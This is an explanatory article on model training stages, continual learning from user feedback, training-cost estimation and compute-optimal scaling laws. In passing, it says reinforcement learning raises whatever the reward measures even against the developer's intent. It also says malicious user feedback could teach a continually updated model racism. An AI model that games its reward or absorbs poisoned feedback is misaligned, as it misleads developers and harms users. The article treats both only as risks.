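# The cost of training large AI models, and what cheap continual updates from user feedback could change

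## How large models are trained, released and replaced

A large language model is a computer program that calculates which word is likely to come next in a text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Developers train a model, usually for weeks or months on large numbers of specialised chips. They then release a version whose internal numbers stay the same until a newer version replaces it. With continual updating from user feedback, the developer instead keeps changing the model while people use it, and uses their reactions as training material. At least one company already does this for tools that help programmers write code.

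### What training changes

A model's behaviour depends on its parameters, or weights, which are adjustable numbers that the program uses in multiplications and additions to turn an input into a prediction. The Allen Institute for AI released the Olmo 3 family of models in late 2025, in versions with 7 billion and 32 billion weights. The institute published the data, code and intermediate versions along with the finished weights, so an outsider can follow the larger model through its whole training, which *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes.

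The program first cuts text into tokens. A common word is usually one token and a rare word several. At each position in a training text, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the training software checks how much probability went to the token that actually came next. The penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability. If the model gave the right token a probability of 0.5, the penalty is 0.69; if it gave 0.01, the penalty is 4.6. The average over all N tokens is the loss, or log-perplexity, and a lower loss means better prediction:

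loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token | the tokens before it; weights)

The software then works out, for each weight, how much the loss would rise or fall if that weight moved slightly. This set of slopes is the gradient. In the simplest form of the method, every weight takes a small step downhill:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate sets the size of each update. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, it rose to a peak of 0.0006 over the first 2,000 updates and then declined. Each update used about 8 million tokens, and the main run covered 5.5 trillion, so it took well over 600,000 updates. Everything the model can do at the end comes from these updates, since nobody writes facts or grammar rules into it by hand.

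The arithmetic done in training is counted in FLOP, where one FLOP is one addition or multiplication. The amount varies widely between models. Ettinger and colleagues, who studied which tests are informative for models of different sizes, looked at models trained with 10^18 to 10^25 FLOP.

### From raw text to an assistant

Training happens in stages that differ in their data and in what counts as doing well. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 went through the following stages.

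| Stage | Training material | Chips and time |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.5 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, code and other text | 512 chips for 9.5 days, then 1,024 for 35 days |
| Midtraining | 100 billion tokens per run, weighted towards mathematics, code and question answering | two parallel runs on 512 chips each, 1.5 days |
| Long-context extension | 100 billion tokens, including many long documents | 1,024 chips, about 1 day |
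| Supervised finetuning | example prompts with good responses | four trial runs on 256 chips each, about 2 days with tests |
| Preference tuning | pairs of a better and a worse response | 64 chips per trial run, 18 hours in principle, several days in practice |
| Reinforcement learning | prompts, with scores for the model's own answers | about 5 days |

Pretraining uses most of the chip time and produces a model that continues text fluently but does not reliably behave like an assistant. It may respond to a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. All later training that shapes behaviour and skills is called post-training. The boundary between the two is not sharp. For example, the Olmo team put instructions and worked reasoning into the midtraining data to prepare the model for post-training.

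Post-training usually starts with supervised finetuning, which uses the same arithmetic as before but trains the model on prompts paired with responses worth imitating. The model learns the style of these examples as well as their content, sometimes more than the developers want. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the paper on Olmo 3's predecessor, reports that synthetic examples mentioning a date cutoff were associated with invented cutoff dates and with answers that opened by identifying the speaker as an AI language model. The developers filtered out those examples.

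Preference tuning needs only a judgement about which of two responses is better, not a perfect response to copy. Training then raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one.

In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, each answer receives a numerical score called the reward, and the update makes high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less so. In mathematics the reward can come from comparing the final answer with the known solution, and in programming from running the code. The developer needs a way to score answers but does not have to write them, and the model can arrive at solutions that appear in no example. The weakness is that training raises whatever the reward measures, even if the developer intended something else.

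Ettinger and colleagues estimate that the whole process took about 56 days and cost $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour, excluding the experiments that produced the recipe. After the first release, they continued their best reinforcement learning run for another 21 days on 224 chips and published the result as Olmo 3.1 Think, which they report performs better. The extra training took roughly 113,000 chip-hours, compared with some 977,000 for the main pretraining run. A developer who builds on existing weights can therefore produce a new version with about 12% of the compute used in the largest stage of the old one.

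### Release, fixed weights and retirement

Commercial developers disclose much less, but the outline is similar. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, the company pretrained the model and then used post-training to shape it into an assistant. During training, Anthropic saves copies of the model's weights, called snapshots or checkpoints. It generally tests several of them for dangerous capabilities and bases its final decision on the release candidate and the trend leading up to it. Unless the card notes otherwise, the published results are for the final snapshot.

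Customers get that snapshot. Anthropic promises developers that models with the same snapshot date are identical on every platform and do not change. Newer model names have no date, but Anthropic says each still refers to one fixed set of weights, not to whichever version is latest. A company with a product built on the model can therefore count on it behaving tomorrow roughly as it did in last week's tests.

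The drawback of this stability is that a model's knowledge becomes outdated. Claude Sonnet 4.5 carries the snapshot date 29 September 2025. Its training data ran to July 2025, though Anthropic described its knowledge as reliable only up to January of that year. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page, the company announced the model's retirement on 30 September 2026, recommended Claude Sonnet 5.5 as a replacement, and retired the model on 30 November. Requests to a retired model fail. By its last day, the model's reliable knowledge was 22 months old, and anything newer had to come from a web search or from what users typed.

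Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that the company retires models because keeping them available is costly and complicated. Anthropic preserves the old weights and advises customers to test their applications on the replacement well before the change. This advice is sensible because a successor may be better on average but worse at the task a customer cares about.

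### Why a correction does not last

When a user tells a chatbot that it has misnamed a function in her company's software, and it uses the right name for the rest of the conversation, the model's weights have not changed, even though it appears to have learned something.

A model calculates the probability of the next token from its weights and the preceding text, which is called the context. When a user corrects the model, the correction becomes part of the context and changes the model's predictions, but the weights stay the same. The correction affects only that conversation and is lost when it ends, whereas training would change the weights and therefore the model's answers to everyone. The context also has a maximum length, about 65,000 tokens for Olmo 3.

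Many chatbots seem to remember things from one conversation to the next. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that Claude does this by storing notes in a separate database and consulting them when needed. Users can see, edit or delete any of these notes in the settings. Nobody can delete a fact from the model's weights this way, because it isn't stored in any single number.

There are good reasons to leave a model's weights unchanged. Transformer points out that if every piece of user feedback changed the model, malicious users could teach it to be racist, and even well-meaning users could gradually erode its original training. The loss of old abilities through new training is known as catastrophic forgetting. Safety tests are also run on a particular snapshot of the model, and each later change to the weights makes the results weaker evidence about the current model.

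User feedback can still reach the weights, but more slowly. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), a disclosure form for Claude Opus 5, states that the company used data from user interactions in training. Chats and coding sessions may go into the training data if the user reports feedback, for instance with the thumbs buttons, or otherwise permits it. The woman who corrected the function name might therefore contribute to a model that comes out months later. That model might still get the name wrong, since her correction would be a tiny part of a text collection of more than 10 trillion tokens.

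Olmo 3.1 shows that developers can update a model without retraining it on everything it already learned. Transformer also writes that they must retrain it on all of that plus the new material, which is too strong. But Olmo 3.1 had more practice at the kinds of task it was already training on, and adding new knowledge without damaging the old is harder.

### Offline, online, on-policy and continual learning

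Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, has cut the time it takes to turn user feedback into an updated model to a few hours. Its Tab feature predicts the programmer's next edit and suggests it, and the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. The feature handles over 400 million requests a day, which gives Cursor a large record of the suggestions people accepted and ignored. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) explains how the company trains on this record.

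In a simplified version of the scheme, an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

which is above zero only when p exceeds 25 per cent. Training that raises the average reward therefore pushes the model to make suggestions that have at least a one-in-four chance of acceptance and otherwise to show nothing.

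Cursor could save a month of these records and train on them as a fixed collection, which would be offline learning. This is simple, and the engineers can inspect the data first. But after some training, the new version will suggest different edits from the old one, and the records contain no reactions to those.

In online learning, data collection and training alternate. Cursor releases a model to users, gathers their reactions, updates the weights and repeats the process with the new version. When Jain described it, each round took 1.5 to 2 hours. GitHub, by contrast, has improved the comparable feature of its Copilot assistant through separate model updates since launch, several of them major.

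The reason for the hurry is that the method needs on-policy data, meaning data produced by the same version of the model that is being trained. (In reinforcement learning, the policy is the model seen as a rule for choosing actions.) The basic formula is

gradient of expected reward = average of [reward × gradient of ln π(action | situation)]

where π is the probability that the model gives to an action. The average runs over actions chosen by the current model. Once an update has changed the weights, yesterday's suggestions are a sample from a different model, and the formula no longer strictly holds for them. The only way to find out how users react to the new version is to show it to them.

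Data can be on-policy without any users. The OLMo 2 developers, for example, used on-policy preference data in post-training, before release. An online system can also train on stale data if users' reactions arrive too late.

Continual learning requires a model to keep learning new things without losing what it learned before. Suppose a popular programming library renames half its functions. A Tab model that learned continually would start to suggest the new names within days and would still complete old code correctly for programmers who had not switched. Frequent updates alone do not guarantee this, because a model could adapt to each week's users and get steadily worse at tasks those users did not need.

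Cursor has since applied the approach to Composer, a model that carries out longer programming tasks. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle of about five hours in which the company collects billions of tokens of user interactions, turns users' responses into rewards and adjusts all the weights. It then tests the updated model and deploys it if it finds no serious regressions. Composer's weights are still fixed between deployments, so a programmer's correction doesn't immediately change the model, just as a Claude user's doesn't, but an updated version of Composer may replace it the same day.

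### Sooner, or more capable?

If updates became cheap and came from real use, would developers just refresh their models sooner, or would the models gain abilities they would otherwise lack?

Refreshing would be quite valuable by itself. It would shrink the 22-month gap in Sonnet 4.5's knowledge to weeks or days, and the correction to the function name might take effect while it was still useful. But a developer willing to wait could get the same result by later training a new model on the same information.

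The published result for Cursor Tab is closer to this modest reading. Jain reports that the new model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions and that users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. If the second figure is relative and the number of requests stayed the same, the number of accepted suggestions rose by about 1 per cent (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Programmers were interrupted less often, which they presumably liked, but the figures are little evidence that the model could predict edits it previously could not. The result is also a company's account of its own product, and concerns a narrow task.

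The more ambitious answer depends on whether real use provides something a developer cannot get any other way. Jackson and colleagues think it does, because a simulated computer is fairly easy to build for training but a simulated user introduces errors, and deployment replaces that user with a real one. The on-policy argument suggests a further benefit. A better model takes on tasks and gets into situations that its predecessor never reached, and reactions to those could train a model that is better still. Old records would not contain that experience, however long the developer waited. Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Some regard the lack of continual learning as a main obstacle to general-purpose AI, while others expect larger models and longer contexts to make up for it.

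The two answers imply different results for an experiment that would be expensive to run. Researchers would update one copy of a model through use, train another offline with the same compute and equally recent information, and check whether the first can do anything that the second cannot.

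## Estimating what a training run costs

The cost of that experiment, and of continually updating a model through use, depends on what a given amount of training costs. Developers rarely publish what they spend on training, but outsiders can roughly estimate it for many models from the size of the model, the amount of text and the type of chip.

### From tokens to dollars

The calculation goes from arithmetic to chip time to money:

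training compute (FLOP) = 6 × active parameters × tokens

chip-hours = training compute ÷ (peak FLOP per second of one chip × utilisation × 3,600)

cost = chip-hours × price per chip-hour

Active parameters are the weights that a model uses for any one token. Olmo 3 uses all of its weights for every token. Many newer models have a mixture-of-experts design, in which a layer contains many alternative blocks of weights ("experts") and a small calculation picks a few of them for each token. The other blocks do no arithmetic for that token. Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical top speed that a training run achieves. It is always well below 100 per cent because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips.

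The 6 is the number of operations each weight requires when the model trains on one token. In the forward pass, the model multiplies the weight w by an incoming number x and adds the product to a running total, which takes two operations. In the backward pass, the training software works back from the error to find the gradient, and it calculates two results at each weight. If g is the slope of the loss at the weight's output, then g × x gives the slope for the weight itself. The software also calculates g × w and passes it back to the previous layer to find the slopes there. Each result takes a multiplication and an addition, so the backward pass takes four operations, which brings the total to six.

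This is an approximation whose main omission is part of the attention calculation, in which the model compares each token with earlier ones. That work grows with the length of the text, so the rule underestimates the compute needed to train on very long documents. The rule covers only tokens that the model trains on. Generating text requires only the forward pass, about 2 FLOP per active parameter per token. Reinforcement learning requires both generation and training, since the model has to write its answers before it can learn from them.

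### DeepSeek-V3 as a worked example

The Chinese company DeepSeek published both the inputs to this calculation and the answer, so its V3 model is a good test. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and the developers pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The compute is

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

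DeepSeek used Nvidia's H800 chip. Denain and Wu (2026) put the chip's peak speed at 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second for 16-bit numbers in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for the research institute Epoch AI. For pretraining on such chips, they assume a utilisation of 15 to 35 per cent and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. At 25 per cent and $2, the run would take 3.7 million chip-hours and cost $7.4 million. Across their full ranges, the estimate runs from about $4 million to about $18 million. Nearly all of this spread comes from utilisation and price, because DeepSeek disclosed the exact numbers of parameters and tokens.

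The "DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report" lists the chip-hours used at each stage of training. Pretraining took 2.664 million, the extension to longer contexts 119,000 and post-training 5,000, for a total of 2.788 million. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $5.576 million.

Dividing the compute by the pretraining time shows whether these hours are believable:

(3.3 × 10^24) ÷ (2.664 million × 3,600) ≈ 3.4 × 10^14 FLOP per second per chip

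This is 35 per cent of the 16-bit peak. But DeepSeek did part of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which the chip handles faster. Against the 8-bit peak that Denain and Wu use, 1.513 × 10^15, utilisation was 23 per cent. Neither percentage is exact, because the run mixed the two formats, but both are ordinary. The same division for Olmo 3's main run gives about 3.0 × 10^14 per chip. A result above 100 per cent would have meant that one of the numbers was wrong. A plausible result is weaker evidence that they are right, because it would still have looked reasonable if the chips had run at half the speed for twice as long.

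*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) checks the same model with more detailed formulas that include the number of layers and the context length. The formulas give 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP and about 2.5 million chip-hours, roughly 10 per cent below the reported total. But the predicted cost is $2.9 million, about half of DeepSeek's figure, because the paper assumes a much lower price for computing.

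The developers wrote that the $5.6 million covers only the official training of V3 and excludes earlier research and trial runs on architectures, algorithms and data. It also excludes salaries. The figure became famous as the price of building a leading AI model, but the developers never claimed it was. The $2 is an assumed rental price, since DeepSeek trained V3 on a cluster of 2,048 chips that it describes as its own. A company without such a cluster would first have to buy or rent one. During post-training, the developers also transferred reasoning skills to V3 from another of their models, from the R1 series, and the table of costs excludes the cost of making that model.

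At DeepSeek's rate of 180,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens, training on a billion more tokens would take 180 chip-hours, or $360. This is a first estimate of what an update might cost, and it excludes collecting the data and testing the result.

### Training costs up to 2024

When the developer owns the chips, a rental price only approximates what it spent on them for a training run. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) therefore estimates what the hardware cost its owners. It covers 41 models published between October 2015 and the end of 2023, each among the ten models with the most training compute when it came out.

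For each model they estimated the purchase price of the chips, servers and network, and charged the training run with the value that this equipment lost while the run was using it. From the historical improvement in chips they inferred that equipment keeps about 72 per cent of its value after a year. The formula is

hardware cost ≈ value per chip at the start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32

where 8,760 is the number of hours in a year and 0.32 is the yearly rate of depreciation. Suppose a chip, with its share of the server and network, is worth $30,000 when training begins. Each hour of training then costs about $1.10, to which the researchers add electricity. The formula charges nothing for hours in which the chip sits idle, although the owner pays for those too.

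By this method, GPT-4 was the most expensive publicly announced model, at $40 million, followed by Google's Gemini Ultra at $30 million. The cost of frontier models had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Cottier and colleagues also estimated costs from cloud companies' public rental prices. They found almost the same growth, 2.5 times a year, but costs were about twice as high on average. They think the rental figures are too high for most frontier models, because large developers own their hardware or negotiate private rates.

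They also estimated the full cost of developing GPT-3, GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and Meta's OPT-175B, including experiments and research staff. Staff accounted for 29 to 49 per cent of the total, or 19 to 33 per cent excluding company shares, and energy for only 2 to 6 per cent. The staff figures are rough because, for three of the models, the researchers assumed that each person credited on the model's paper had spent between 5 and 80 per cent of their working time on the project. Even so, staff pay was clearly a large expense, and calculations based on chip-hours leave it out.

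### Growth since then, and the closed models of 2026

More recent figures are higher. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020, and training costs by a factor of 3.5 a year. Costs rise more slowly than compute because chips improve. Dividing 5 by 3.5 implies that a dollar buys about 43 per cent more training compute each year, close to Epoch AI's separate estimate that chip performance per dollar has grown by 49 per cent a year since 2023. Better training methods also reduce the compute needed for a given level of performance, but developers have used the savings to build more capable models rather than spend less.

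These growth rates are poorly suited to estimating the cost of a particular model, because a modest difference in the rate compounds into a large difference in cost. If costs start at $40 million for GPT-4 in March 2023 and grow 2.4 times a year, they reach about $1.1 billion at the start of 2027, as Cottier and colleagues projected. If they grow 3.5 times a year, they reach $4.7 billion, about four times as much.

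There appears to be no reliable public estimate of the training cost of any closed frontier model released in 2026, because developers have not published the numbers needed for the first step of the calculation. Anthropic, for example, has disclosed roughly how much text it collected for Claude Opus 5, but not how many parameters are active or how many tokens the model processed in training. Any precise cost quoted for such a model is based on either inside information or a guess about its size.

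### The research around the final run

Before the final training run, a developer's researchers try out ideas at smaller scales, generate artificial training data and train models that the company never releases. Denain and Wu estimated what share of compute spending on research and development (R&D) goes to the final runs of released models. For OpenAI, they used Epoch AI's earlier estimate. MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers, had disclosed their spending when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026.

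| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | about $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

For the two Chinese companies, the total comes from their accounts, but the cost of the final runs is an estimate. Denain and Wu took the compute of each published model, converted it to dollars with the formula above, and compared it with spending from one quarter earlier, since companies pay for training before they release the model. The estimates are very uncertain. MiniMax's share depends heavily on its video model Hailuo 02, whose training might have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without that model, the share falls to about 12 per cent.

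Reinforcement learning adds uncertainty because it uses chips less efficiently than pretraining. Denain and Wu put its utilisation at 5 to 20 per cent in their main text but 1 to 10 per cent in their appendix. An operation costs twenty times as much at 1 per cent utilisation as at 20 per cent, so the estimation method becomes less reliable as developers put more of their compute into reinforcement learning.

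One might expect companies behind the frontier to spend a larger share on final runs, since they can copy what already works for others. MiniMax fits this pattern and Z.ai does not, and Denain and Wu say three companies are too few to settle the question. The finding that final runs account for less than half of the spending looks more secure, since it holds for companies whose budgets differ by a factor of about 35.

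Cottier and colleagues assumed a much smaller overhead. They put total development compute at 1.2 to 4 times that of the final run, whereas OpenAI's 9.6 per cent implies a factor of about ten. The estimates differ partly because they cover different things. Cottier and colleagues considered only the work behind one model and relied mostly on evidence from the time of GPT-3, while Denain and Wu count everything a company spends on R&D compute, including basic research and abandoned models. The newer figures also measure dollars rather than operations. Experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so they probably account for a smaller share of operations than of spending.

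If DeepSeek's spending had followed the same pattern, V3's $5.6 million would have been part of an R&D compute budget of $25 million to $58 million. This is only an illustration, because DeepSeek hasn't published that total and the percentages cover all the models a company releases in a year.

### What Anthropic's share prospectus discloses

Anthropic had to publish its accounts before it could sell shares to the American public, so its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, gave outsiders their first detailed view of its spending. Tom's Hardware reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, compared with $2.33 billion a year earlier. Serving paying customers cost $2.38 billion.

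Anthropic does not disclose in the filing how much of the rest went into training, and it runs its chips as "a single, shared resource across all workloads." Tom's Hardware subtracts the cost of serving customers and up to $640 million for free use of Claude, which leaves at least $5.93 billion for training, research and Anthropic's own use of its models. That internal use could be substantial, since Anthropic says Claude writes most of its code.

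Applying Denain and Wu's percentages, 9.6 to 22.6 per cent, to this remainder gives a very rough estimate of what Anthropic's final runs cost: between $0.6 billion and $1.3 billion in six months for all of its released models together. The percentages come from other companies and earlier years, so the true figure could easily lie outside this range.

Anthropic's spending has risen further since June. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*, its compute and infrastructure expenses for the first nine months of 2026 were $14.4 billion, or 329 per cent, higher than in the same period of 2025. That implies a total of about $18.8 billion, including $9.8 billion in the third quarter. Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* also puts the quarter at nearly $10 billion, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. It estimates that compute spending grows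 fourfold each year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. These rates cover serving customers as well as training, so they do not measure how fast the cost of a training run is rising.

Part of the increase comes from how Anthropic bought the capacity. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, links the third-quarter loss to compute the company bought at short notice. Anthropic says such capacity usually costs more per unit than capacity it orders 12 to 18 months ahead. The same training run can therefore cost a company more if it arranges for the chips late.

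### Common errors

Using total instead of active parameters greatly overstates the cost of training a mixture-of-experts model. With all 671 billion parameters, the rule gives DeepSeek-V3 6 × 10^25 FLOP, 18 times the estimate from active parameters alone. The utilisation check reveals the mistake, because each chip would have had to run at more than six times its 16-bit peak speed to do that much work in the reported hours. Chips must still hold the inactive parameters in memory, but these parameters add little to the arithmetic.

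Rent, depreciation and purchase price are also easy to confuse. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware used for GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy, twenty times the $40 million they attribute to the training run. The purchase price matters to a company that wants to enter the business and owns no chips, while the smaller figure is closer to what one more model would cost a company that already has them. Long contracts make renting more like owning. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic owes Google at least $114.5 billion for computing capacity up to 2033, whether it uses the capacity or not. Another training run on those chips would hardly change the bill, though it would take them away from other work.

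The most misleading comparisons are between one company's final training run and another's whole programme. OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 cost about 900 times as much as the official training of DeepSeek-V3. Counting only final runs reduces the ratio to about 90, but OpenAI's figure still covers several models. For GPT-4 alone the ratio is about 7, and even that compares hardware depreciation for GPT-4 with a notional rent for DeepSeek-V3.

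Which figure to use depends on what the developer already knows. A developer with a tested recipe and suitable chips will pay about the cost of the final run, while one that still has to find the recipe will also pay for the failed attempts. The same is true of continual updating. A billion tokens of extra training may cost a few hundred dollars, but a developer could spend far more on experiments to learn which billion tokens to use and how to train on them without damaging the model.

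## Dividing a compute budget between model size, data and reinforcement learning

The rule that training takes 6 FLOP per parameter per token gives the total compute but not the best way to divide it between model size and data. With 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP, a developer can train a model with 280 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens, or one with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens. In 2020 and 2022, two groups of researchers trained many smaller models to find out which split gives better predictions, and they reached different answers. Since late 2024, developers have also had to decide how much of the budget to use for reinforcement learning.

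### A formula for the loss

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, work from the AI company DeepMind, described the loss at the end of pretraining as

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. They found the five constants by training over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and looking for the values that best matched the measured losses. Researchers call a fitted formula of this kind a scaling law.

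E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited text. Some of it is unavoidable, because a phrase like "she ordered a" has several reasonable continuations and nothing in the text determines which one the writer chose. A/N^α is the loss added by finite model size, because a model with few parameters cannot capture every regularity of the language. B/D^β is the loss added by finite data, because training makes a limited number of updates on a sample of all possible text.

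The exponents α and β determine how quickly the penalties shrink. If α is 0.35, doubling the number of parameters cuts the size penalty by about 22%, however large the model already is. Halving the penalty requires a model more than seven times as large.

### Why size and data should grow together

A fixed budget C fixes the product of N and D, since C = 6ND. A developer who makes the model 1 per cent larger must therefore train it on about 1 per cent less text. The larger model lowers the loss by about 0.01 × α × A/N^α, and the missing text raises it by about 0.01 × β × B/D^β. As long as one of these amounts exceeds the other, shifting the budget improves the result. The best split is where they are equal:

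α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

Now suppose the budget grows and the developer spends all of the increase on parameters. The left side shrinks and the right side stays where it was, so the next unit of compute would do more good if it went to data. If α and β are equal, the balance holds only when N and D grow by the same factor, which means that each grows with the square root of the budget. For unequal exponents, substituting D = C/(6N) gives

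N grows in proportion to C^(β/(α+β)), and D in proportion to C^(α/(α+β))

The advice to scale model size and data equally depends on the measurement that the exponents α and β are close. Researchers first believed that most of any increase in compute should go into larger models, which would be right if α were much smaller than β.

### Kaplan, Chinchilla and a correction

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) found that loss falls smoothly as models, data and compute grow, and that the network's shape, such as its depth relative to its width, matters little. From models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, it concluded that the best model size grows as C^0.73, where C is compute, and the best amount of data only as C^0.27. By this estimate, a developer with ten times the compute would do best to make the model about 5.5 times as large and use only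 1.8 times as much text.

Developers accordingly increased model size much more than training data. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and Megatron-Turing NLG, from Microsoft and Nvidia, had 530 billion, but all three were trained on roughly 300 billion tokens.

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best split in three ways. First, they trained models of fixed sizes in runs of different lengths. Second, they varied the model size within each of nine compute budgets and found that loss was lowest at an intermediate size. Third, they fitted the formula above to all the results. The three methods gave exponents for model size of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, well below 0.73. These results led to a rule of thumb of about 20 training tokens per parameter.

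Hoffmann and colleagues trace part of the disagreement to the learning rate, which normally declines over a training run. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule for every model and took some of their losses from partway through. A model at that point has not yet had the small updates that come at the end, so its loss is higher than that of a model whose schedule was meant to finish there. Short runs therefore looked worse than they were. With a small budget it seemed best to train a smaller model for longer, so the ideal size appeared to grow more steeply with the budget than it should. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also notes that Kaplan and colleagues left embeddings out of their parameter counts. These are the weights that turn tokens into lists of numbers, and they make up a large share of a small model. The paper retests the 2022 method under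 various disturbances and finds its guidance robust.

DeepMind then tested the prediction by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same compute as Gopher. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6 per cent and Gopher 60.0 per cent. Chinchilla did better in 51 subjects and worse in four. This is strong evidence, but it comes from a single pair of large models, which also differed slightly in how the software split text into tokens and calculated parameter updates.

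In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found an error in the 2022 paper's formula without access to the original data. They extracted data on 240 training runs from a chart in that paper, reading model size and compute from each dot's position and loss from its colour. The published formula fitted these points badly. It also implied a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, although DeepMind had used 20 for Chinchilla, and its confidence intervals were so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs.

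There were two causes. DeepMind's fitting software had stopped too early because it averaged the errors where it should have added them up, as the original researchers confirmed. They had also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28 in print, which is enough to inflate the data penalty by about 13 per cent for a typical run. Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the formula and obtained

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

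The exponents are now nearly equal, and the best ratio is again about 20. The correction changed the constants but supported the original advice.

### What ten times the compute buys

Readers can estimate Chinchilla's loss from the corrected constants with simple arithmetic. The second column below shows the result of multiplying compute by ten and dividing the increase equally between model size and data, which each grow by a factor of 3.16.

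| | 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 221 billion parameters, 4.4 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP | 5.9 × 10^24 FLOP |
| E | 1.8172 | 1.8172 |
| Size penalty | 0.0815 | 0.0546 |
| Data penalty | 0.0752 | 0.0493 |
| Loss | 1.9739 | 1.9211 |

Ten times the compute lowers the loss by 0.053, or 2.7 per cent, and the next factor of ten would lower it by only 0.035. The exact split has a smaller effect. The loss would be 1.929 if all of the extra compute went into parameters and 1.931 if it all went into data, so even these extreme splits achieve more than 80 per cent of the 0.053 reduction. The inefficiency becomes large when developers follow the wrong rule over many factors of ten.

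Spending ten times as much on training lowers the loss by only 2.7 per cent because most of the loss is E, which no amount of training can remove. The part above E falls by a third. The loss is also an average per token, so small differences multiply over a text. A drop of 0.053 means that the model gives the right token about 5 per cent more probability on a typical step, which raises the probability of a whole 1,000-token document by a factor of nearly 10^23.

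A small difference in loss can accompany a large difference in benchmark scores. By the same formula, Gopher's loss should be about 2.000, only 0.026 higher than Chinchilla's. That difference is half the gain in the table, but Chinchilla scored 7.6 percentage points higher than Gopher on MMLU. The formula can't predict which abilities improve, and a small drop in average loss might come from large improvements on a few difficult tokens, such as the result of a calculation.

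These figures are not accurate to four decimal places. The standard error of E is 0.03, more than half of the calculated gain, so the difference between two losses is more trustworthy than either loss alone. The constants apply only to DeepMind's text mixture and tokenizer. The models used to fit them had at most about 16 billion parameters and 500 billion training tokens, so both columns are extrapolations.

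The form of the equation may also be slightly wrong. It adds the two penalties, so more text helps a small model as much as a large one. *Skaling* (2026) tests a formula in which the penalties interact, as they did in Kaplan and colleagues' equation. In one large collection of training runs, the new formula's error on models larger than those used to fit it was about a third of the additive formula's. The advantage was much smaller in some other comparisons.

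### Why developers train small models for longer

The larger Olmo 3 model was deliberately trained on 172 tokens per parameter in its main run, more than eight times the Chinchilla ratio of 20. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the Chinchilla ratio is best only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. A company that sells access to a model also needs compute to run it, about 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token the model reads or writes.

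A developer could match Chinchilla's loss with a model half its size by training it on more data. With 35 billion parameters, the size penalty rises to 0.104, so the data penalty has to fall to 0.053, which takes 3.6 trillion tokens. Training then takes 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP, 30 per cent more than Chinchilla. But the smaller model uses 70 billion FLOP instead of 140 billion for each token it processes in use, so the saving offsets the extra training compute after about 2.5 trillion tokens. A service with as many requests as Cursor Tab, 400 million a day, would process that many tokens in under a week if each request involved 1,000 tokens.

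By the formula, a model with fewer than about 11 billion parameters could never match Chinchilla, however much data it was trained on, because its size penalty alone would exceed Chinchilla's two penalties combined. Well above that size, straying from the optimum raises the loss only slightly. With these constants, a model with Olmo 3's size and data has a loss only about 0.01 higher than the best split of the same compute would give, and it is less than half the size of the model that split would produce.

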